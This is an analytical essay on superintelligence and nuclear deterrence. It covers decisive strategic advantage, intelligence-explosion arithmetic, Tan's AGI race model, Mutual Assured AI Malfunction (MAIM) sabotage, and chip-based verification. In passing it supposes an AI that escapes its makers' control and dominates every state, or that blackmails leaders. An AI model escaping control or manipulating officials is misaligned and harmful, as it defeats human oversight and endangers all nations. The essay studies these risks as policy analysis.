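Machine judgement would not be a revolution in the sense that nuclear weapons were, because it gives no state a new way to punish a rival and leaves the missiles and submarines unchanged. Jervis uses "revolution" to mean a change in what war can achieve, while Payne uses it to mean a change in who, or what, decides how to fight. Either change can happen without the other, so calling one of them deeper is mostly a choice of definition.

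The revolution Payne describes could still undo the practical benefits of the one Jervis described. If leaders relied on software that treated a tactical nuclear strike as an ordinary move, two states could start a nuclear war that neither could win.

A machine might instead follow Jervis's advice better than the officials who spent the Cold War looking for an advantage, if it consistently ranked annihilation as the worst outcome and gave no weight to prestige or humiliation. Its government would still have to convince the rival that the machine was cautious without suggesting that every threat was a bluff. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and signalled it truthfully, and its opponents took advantage.

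## Superintelligence as a decisive weapon

A superintelligence could change the balance of weapons by inventing new ones, which a machine that only advises a government would not do. Some writers expect the first state with a superintelligence to dominate all the others. They compare its position with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but expect the new monopoly to last.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to give its holder complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep it indefinitely.

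Proponents disagree about what would happen to nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead distinguishes *subnuclear dominance*, which would let a state subdue its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrents intact, from a *strategic monopoly*, which would also cancel those deterrents and so undo the nuclear revolution.

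The claim has three premises:

1. AI that does AI research improves so quickly that the leading state pulls far ahead.
2. That state can turn its machines' intelligence into military power.
3. It can do so before its rivals catch up or interfere.

Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of cognitive task, because many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

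### What the atomic monopoly was worth

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* suggests that the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. The history makes this doubtful. The monopoly lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. During that time, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly.

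One reason is that the arsenal was tiny. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948. If each yielded 20 kilotons, they totalled about 3.7 equivalent megatons, less than 1 per cent of the 400 that analysts associate with McNamara. The bombs could have devastated many Soviet cities, but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that senior officers also argued for preventive war, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

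For this reason Pimpale includes willingness in the definition of a decisive advantage. An advantage is decisive only if its owner could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly choose to do so. The United States in the late 1940s did not meet this definition.

A state with superintelligence might meet it more easily. Superintelligence could speed up all military research, including the design of the next weapon, which an atomic bomb cannot do, so a lead could produce a larger lead. It might also let the state stop a rival without killing millions of people, for instance by disabling the rival's computers, and Eisenhower's objection would then be much weaker.

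In 1945, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate against an American attack. Today, Russia and China can destroy American cities, and the United States can destroy theirs. To use superintelligence as a decisive weapon, whichever state gets it first will therefore have to disarm a nuclear power.

### How fast a lead could grow

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". How much this helps whoever is ahead in AI depends on whether each improvement comes faster than the last.

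Suppose the research ability of the leader's AI doubles in the first year and a rival follows the same path seven months behind, which is Pimpale's estimate of China's lag. The table shows how many times more capable the leader's AI would be than the rival's.

| Time each further doubling takes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less than the one before | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
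| The same | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% more than the one before | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

In the top row, the gap widens sharply towards the end. The formula gives infinite ability after 40 months, so something would have to slow the process before then, and the size of the final lead depends on when that happens.

Experts disagree about which row is closest to the truth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, reviewed the evidence in October 2026. It points out that AI coding agents already do crucial work in building new AI, which is arguably an early stage of the process Good described. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecast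 in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave a much later date, with an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts have quickly moved earlier since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. In the same survey, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

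Sceptics doubt the predicted consequences of superintelligence more than its predicted arrival date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have its effects as it spreads slowly through society, not through a sudden breakthrough (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Even very fast progress would not necessarily produce a decisive lead. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of progress at today's pace. That is longer than the atomic monopoly lasted, and the lead would cover many technologies at once. But in 1983 Marshal Ogarkov thought the Soviet Union was a generation or two behind technologically, and still nobody could safely attack it.

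In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that AI at capability level 30 might defeat AI at level 15, although no single step, such as from 29 to 30, is decisive. Pimpale observes that early theorists imagined AI going from human level to strong superintelligence within hours or weeks. Because today's models need long and expensive training, he expects this change to take months or years, during which several projects might be improving rapidly at the same time.

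### From intelligence to weapons

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case against a strategic monopoly in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He begins with the limits of superintelligence, since nobody can say what it could do.

No amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics, or predict which line of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. A navy could choose its submarines' patrol areas in the same way. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and the people who build and use the drones, whose interests often conflict, have to make thousands of small decisions.

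Fearon then considers a series of threats. If AI could break into the command network for a country's nuclear weapons, the country could disconnect that network from all others. If AI gave a country a perfect missile shield, its rival could smuggle in small nuclear bombs, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon concedes only that an AI that could find all of those bombs as well "would really be something". He has no answer to an AI that brainwashes or blackmails the country's leaders or the people who run the command network, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

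Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They compare people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that any particular way of disarming a rival would work.

Pimpale expects a superintelligence's first dangerous inventions to be ones that engineers already foresee and would develop within 20 to 50 years without its help. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, adds that scientists in many countries knew in advance how important it might be. Pimpale also thinks a state bent on domination would use the first method that worked, because its rivals might catch up while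 it waited for a better one. If he is right, a new superintelligence would begin with tools such as better sonar and missile interceptors, and would face the physical obstacles that already protect submarines and mobile launchers.

Those tools take time to build. Pimpale himself allows two to five years for turning a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to disarm a rival. He also expects weapons to become much cheaper, which would let the leader buy more of them, but the leader would still have to launch the satellites and put the sensors in the sea.

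Adoption takes time too. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared his company's newest work to the Manhattan Project. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued against this view in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay published that September. According to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), they argue that Washington and Silicon Valley are preoccupied with superintelligence while China steadily improves AI and deploys it, especially in robotics. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, so it would be unwise to assume that AGI is far away, but their point about adoption does not depend on that. A country that invents superintelligence but has few robots and slow factories may gain less from it, at first, than a rival with slightly worse software and far more machines.

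### Whether rivals can respond in time

Spies helped the Soviet Union shorten the atomic monopoly, and they could help a state that is behind in AI catch up. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy the finished product, not just the plans. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would keep out the most capable state hackers. A rival can also *distil* a model by training its own on the answers the better model gives to ordinary customers.

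Stealing the leader's AI does not help a country that lacks the chips to run it, and helps less if the AI improves so quickly that a copy is out of date within weeks. Even so, the leader would have to protect its secrets until it had built the new weapons, while sharing those secrets with more and more engineers and soldiers.

Even *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that existing arsenals give rivals more time. The claim about a lasting monopoly holds only if the leader wins before others catch up, and a delay of a few years might be long enough for China to do so, though perhaps not for North Korea.

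### Recognising the threshold

Aircraft collected radioactive particles after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. Even so, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials in Washington did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence. The first superintelligence would leave no such trace. Outsiders could count a company's data centres and estimate how much electricity they used, but this would only show how much computing the company was doing, not what its software could do.

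Superintelligence has no agreed threshold. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions of AGI that range from doing economically useful thinking to being a new form of life. Horowitz points out that people once regarded playing checkers, chess or Go as a sign of real machine intelligence, but dismissed each as mere programming once a computer could do it. Governments may therefore recognise superintelligence only gradually, some time after it exists.

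A rival that does not notice the leader crossing the threshold will not react, which gives the leader time. But the leader cannot be sure how far ahead it is unless it knows what its rival has built in secret. It also gains no bargaining power from its superiority unless others believe in it. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. Those that depend on secrecy are useful only in an actual attack, so he expects them to cause more harm. Brodie feared a concealed atomic monopoly for a similar reason.

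A government might also wrongly believe that its rival has crossed the threshold. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests that reaching AGI faster and more openly might be safer. Brundage, also in that volume, disagrees because haste already leads companies to neglect safety.

Better detection would not necessarily reassure states. About five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) expects that reliable monitoring of AI projects would keep states calm while AGI was far off. Tan thinks it could cause a sprint near the end, however, because a state that learned it was about to lose might deploy its own system before it was safe.

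### A nuclear standoff and a race to AGI

Tan's wider argument is that the fear of catastrophe restrains states in a nuclear standoff but not in a race to AGI. In the nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that costs I. With probability p it disarms the rival and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that does damage D. A state that waits loses nothing, so striking pays only if

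V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

In the race, p is the chance that AGI does what its developers intend, and D is the damage if it does not. That damage falls on both countries, whichever of them built the system. The state that deploys first can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. The state that comes second wins nothing and can expect −(1 − p)D. The damage is the same in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison, and deploying first pays if

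V > I / p

Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000.

| p | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to justify deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 122 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 100 |

More severe nuclear retaliation raises every figure in the middle column and leaves the right-hand column unchanged. If the prize is 50 and p is 0.9, a state that deploys AGI first can expect to lose 65, but it deploys anyway because it would lose 100 by coming second. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here between 11 and 122, the "suicide region".

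The contrast arises partly because a nuclear state expects its rival to do nothing if left alone, whereas a state in the AI race expects its rival to deploy AGI soon. If both AI powers waited, each would lose nothing, which is better than losing 65. Waiting would also be unsafe in the nuclear case if a state were certain that its rival was about to attack. Tan defends his model by arguing that the AI race has already begun. He contrasts it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race and in which mutual restraint can be stable if losing control would do more harm than the first mover would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

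The model also assumes that the loser of the race has no second strike. Tan justifies this by saying that AGI would give the winner absolute domination in every field, which is the claim in dispute. If the loser kept its missiles, a winner who tried to subjugate it might face, say, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that inflicted a loss of 1,000. That expected loss of 100 would reduce the value of the winner's prize, so at p = 0.9 the prize needed would rise from 11 to 111, almost as high as in the nuclear standoff. The threat of retaliation would be fairly credible, because a state about to lose its independence has little left to protect by holding back.

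A winner could avoid retaliation by enjoying the economic benefits of AGI and leaving its rival alone, but the race would then no longer be winner-takes-all. If the loser kept a share S of the benefits, the prize needed to justify deploying first would be I / ((1 − 2S)p). The required prize would be 56 if the loser kept 40 per cent, and no prize would be large enough if it kept half. Tan proposes a treaty to share the gains. An arsenal that protected the loser's independence might secure part of that share without a treaty.

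Current relations between the United States and Russia offer some evidence for this. In the interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States is still limited in what it can force Russia to do. Fearon expects the same limits to apply to a state with AGI, because it still could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities.

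Missiles would give no protection against an AI that had escaped its makers' control. Rendall and colleagues think such a system might dominate every state, including the one that built it. Tan's warning against haste therefore holds even if nuclear deterrence survives.

The belief that AGI would be decisive is also dangerous whether or not it is true. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government that expected to lose its sovereignty might accept the risk of nuclear war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the race is self-defeating, because the assumption that makes winning attractive also gives the other side a reason to fight. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is unlikely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Even then, a frightened government would probably try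 to sabotage the rival's project before it risked a war.

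## Deterrence by sabotage of rival AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the urge to sabotage a rival's AI into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would not attempt to gain dominance through AI because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but MAIM works in nearly the opposite way.

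Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that the proposal is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to threaten sabotage anyway and want to make those threats less dangerous.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors start their argument from what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They regard this as the most likely route to superintelligence.

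1. One state starts a recursion and may pull far ahead.
2. Its rivals are in danger whatever happens next. If the state keeps control of its AI, it may be able to subjugate them. If it loses control, the AI threatens every country.
3. The state cannot reassure them with promises, because nobody could enforce the promises once it was dominant.
4. The rivals therefore spy on the project and sabotage it before it succeeds.
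5. The state expects this, so it holds back or negotiates.

Sabotage would begin with mild measures. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the stages that would follow espionage: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting this way gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

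Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons to think sabotage is easy. The most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down.

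Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this vulnerability to keep the peace by itself. They want governments to tell one another which projects would provoke sabotage and how severe it might become. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill few people, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

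### A threat to the project, not the country

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | A whole society | An AI project, and other targets if the conflict escalates |
| When the blow falls | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's AI becomes decisive |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack, which is hard to miss | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| How certain the damage is | Nearly certain if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, especially if the project is hidden or well defended |
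| Whether the victim can recover | Not for many years, if ever | Probably, by replacing hardware and restarting from a saved copy |

Unlike MAD, which deters by punishment, MAIM deters mainly by denial, because the saboteur tries to make a rival's bid for dominance fail. It becomes punishment only in its last stage, when the saboteur attacks targets unrelated to AI.

To deter a state from pursuing a large prize, denial has to be far more reliable than punishment. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage only wastes the project, the state should still try unless sabotage has more than a 99 per cent chance of success. If the attempt could instead bring nuclear retaliation, with a loss of 10,000, any chance of retaliation above 9 per cent would deter it. If the prize were worth only 20, sabotage that worked half the time would be enough. MAIM therefore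 deters best when superintelligence is least decisive, and rivals have the least reason to fear it in that case.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a related objection. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state goes ahead, because the state has to spend money on protection, may choose less provocative research methods, and reveals its hostility to rivals if it ignores every warning. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it considerably weakens the comparison with MAD, which has to prevent the attack altogether.

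MAIM also requires each side's AI projects to remain easy to destroy, whereas nuclear deterrence is stable when each side's missiles are hard to destroy. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They regard the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and think critics have relied on it too much. The comparison with Iran is more accurate, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the United States, China and Russia could all answer an attack with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

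In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD effective and find that MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, a visible trigger, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. That is true, but anonymous sabotage may not deter the next project. If engineers mistake a sabotaged training run for an ordinary fault, their government won't know that it was being warned.

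### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an intelligence recursion as a red line, such as thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help. MIRI objects that this is close to the last point at which a rival could react. Software that writes ordinary programs can also do AI research, so a state might need very little time to move from acceptable use to a bid for dominance.

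A state could also approach the line gradually, since no single improvement makes AI research autonomous. If people still did 5 per cent of the work at their usual speed and AI did the rest almost instantly, research would go 20 times faster without becoming fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has shut down the power grid to find out exactly what they meant. Delaney adds that NATO countries have never specified when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if they never shot any down.

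These examples show that a vague threat can deter, and an ambiguous line would at least cover a project that is 95 per cent automated. But both governments can recognise a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, whereas a research team that hands slightly more work to AI each month produces no comparable event. Asked in a Lawfare interview whether a particular capability would trigger sabotage, Hendrycks said that it would depend.

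### What a rival can see

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a government has to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, data centres and computing power are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and is far harder to see. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

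A government may lose everything if it misses a rival's bid for superintelligence, but it may also start a war if it reacts to a bid that doesn't exist. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence.

As with missile warnings, even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is such a bid, and a spy agency recognises 90 per cent of bids but mistakes 10 per cent of ordinary projects for them. Of 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 18 as bids and wrongly accuse 98, so more than five in six of its accusations would be false.

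Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect AI-run AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to look more closely. MIRI notes that others think it could happen too fast for rivals to respond.

MIRI also finds the plan to demand inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but it is convincing only if the state making it can already tell when the rival has crossed the line. Spying may partly solve this while AI companies remain easy to penetrate. However, a spy who can watch a project can usually steal from it too, and the victim cannot be sure which the spy intends.

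A defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, argued that theft can count as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. That makes sense if rivals fear the gap itself, but theft would leave both states with the more dangerous AI.

### Delay or defeat

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but both sides kept making progress. The exercises were few, and their results reflect the players' beliefs about AI.

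Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that attacks on data centres would not stop algorithms and chips from improving. As these improve, developers will need less hardware to reach a given level of capability and may be able to spread training over many smaller sites. MAIM could therefore become harder to enforce each year.

A delay can still be valuable if the lead is what matters. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Pimpale estimates, a six-month delay to its AI projects would bring China almost level. But if the United States delayed Chinese AI by six months in return, it would recover its lead, and neither country would have gained anything from the attacks except perhaps six months for work on safety.

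Delaney tries to estimate how likely MAIM is to slow AI, taking China as the saboteur:

| Premise | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months and the United States also backs down. Delaney presents this as the chance of the delay alone, but the delay already happens in the second row, so its chance is 42 per cent by the same figures. The 17-point difference matters because it covers the cases in which China has attacked and the United States has not backed down. All three figures are one analyst's judgement.

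### Striking early and nuclear war

A state with missile submarines at sea loses little by waiting to see whether an alarm is real, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose its chance to stop a rival that is moving its computers underground or is about to succeed. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working today and a 40 per cent chance in a year, a government has reason to act before it has good evidence. AI Frontiers describes how this pressure could reinforce itself, because each side fears that the other will attack first and knows that the other has the same fear.

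Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block their attack, so the threat would be weakest when it mattered most. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race creates this pressure, and that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. They think agreed stages of escalation would give governments options short of war.

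That is a fair reply if the early stages work. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect valuable AI projects to become much better protected, partly because AI can find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. The saboteur might then misjudge where its rival was training its best AI and hit the wrong data centre.

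Mazarr does not find the threat of such an attack credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The most dependable method of sabotage that Delaney describes is nuclear. A few warheads exploded high above the United States could damage electronics and the power grid badly enough to set AI back by years, and no American government would treat that as a limited attack on computers.

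Even a cyberattack could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case American nuclear weapons would deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that an uncontrolled AI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and that they cannot tell whether MAIM would raise it more.

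### Limits built into the chips

Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only until states can verify what their rivals are doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one way to verify this. Each advanced AI chip would come with a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove how the owner was using the chip. For example, it could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the run. A stricter version would prevent the chip from exceeding the limit.

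Rivals would have to trust this processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two hostile blocs could build its own, and that the chip would shut down if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, the chance of catching a cheat would depend heavily on the scale of the cheating:

| Devices with a hidden flaw | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
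|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a secret project that needed tens of thousands of chips, but it would be nearly useless against a thief who needed only one faulty device to copy a finished model. States would also have to track powerful chips made without the second processor, including those already in use.

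The same hardware could replace missile strikes in MAIM. Aarne and Petrie propose a mutual veto, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew a licence. The shutdown would be quick and kill nobody, and the bloc that imposed it could reverse it. But a government whose armed forces relied on those chips would worry that an enemy would switch them off on the first day of a war. It might accept the veto only for research centres, and its rivals would then need to be able to tell those centres from other facilities.

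Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe see that problem as the main obstacle to arms control for AI. Writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance by using separate hardware. This could help with drones, but less with a general-purpose superintelligence, which could be dangerous before anyone used it for military purposes.

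### Promises about nuclear deterrents

A leading state could instead promise not to use AI to undermine its rivals' nuclear forces. It could then keep the economic benefits of its lead, so Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer such a promise to limits on AI itself. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for restricting foreseeable technologies. Rivals can see large missile defences, but not software that finds mobile launchers in existing satellite images. To rule out inventions that nobody has thought of yet, inspectors would have to monitor the leader's entire research system.

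A lagging state has another reason to hesitate to accept the promise, since the leader could break it ten years later, when the lagging state may be too poor and too backward to respond. It has more bargaining power now and may prefer to use that power to demand limits on computing.

Mazarr would instead start with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, none of which would give one country complete superiority. He wants states to hide, disperse and strengthen their AI systems so that nobody is tempted to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it.

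This advice contradicts MAIM. A rival that thinks AI progress is gradual will be less tempted to attack a data centre if it is underground, but a rival that thinks superintelligence would be decisive will see the same data centre as preparation for a bid for dominance. The choice of strategy therefore depends on what the other government believes. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, which favours resilience for now. The same reports suggest that MAIM lacks the shared belief it needs, although a sudden advance in automated research could change minds quickly.

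### Dependence on nuclear weapons

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM would add a shared vulnerability to MAD without replacing it. But MAIM itself depends on nuclear weapons. Without them, a leading state whose data centres were sabotaged could bomb or invade the saboteur, so a weaker rival would probably not attempt sabotage. A nuclear arsenal protects the saboteur from that response, though the victim's own arsenal limits what the saboteur can do.

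The case of Russia shows that deterrence by sabotage depends little on AI projects being mutually vulnerable. Russia has few advanced AI projects for the United States to sabotage, so an American threat to retaliate in kind would mean little to it. The risk of a wider war would restrain Russia from attacking American data centres, and Russia's ability to launch a nuclear second strike would limit how the United States responded to an attack.

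MAIM is therefore better understood as a way to protect nuclear deterrence from superintelligence than as a new form of MAD. A state needs that protection less if it is confident that its missiles would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, because it could then wait to see what its rival's AI could do. A state without that confidence would have to decide whether to attack a rival's data centre before knowing what the AI could do.
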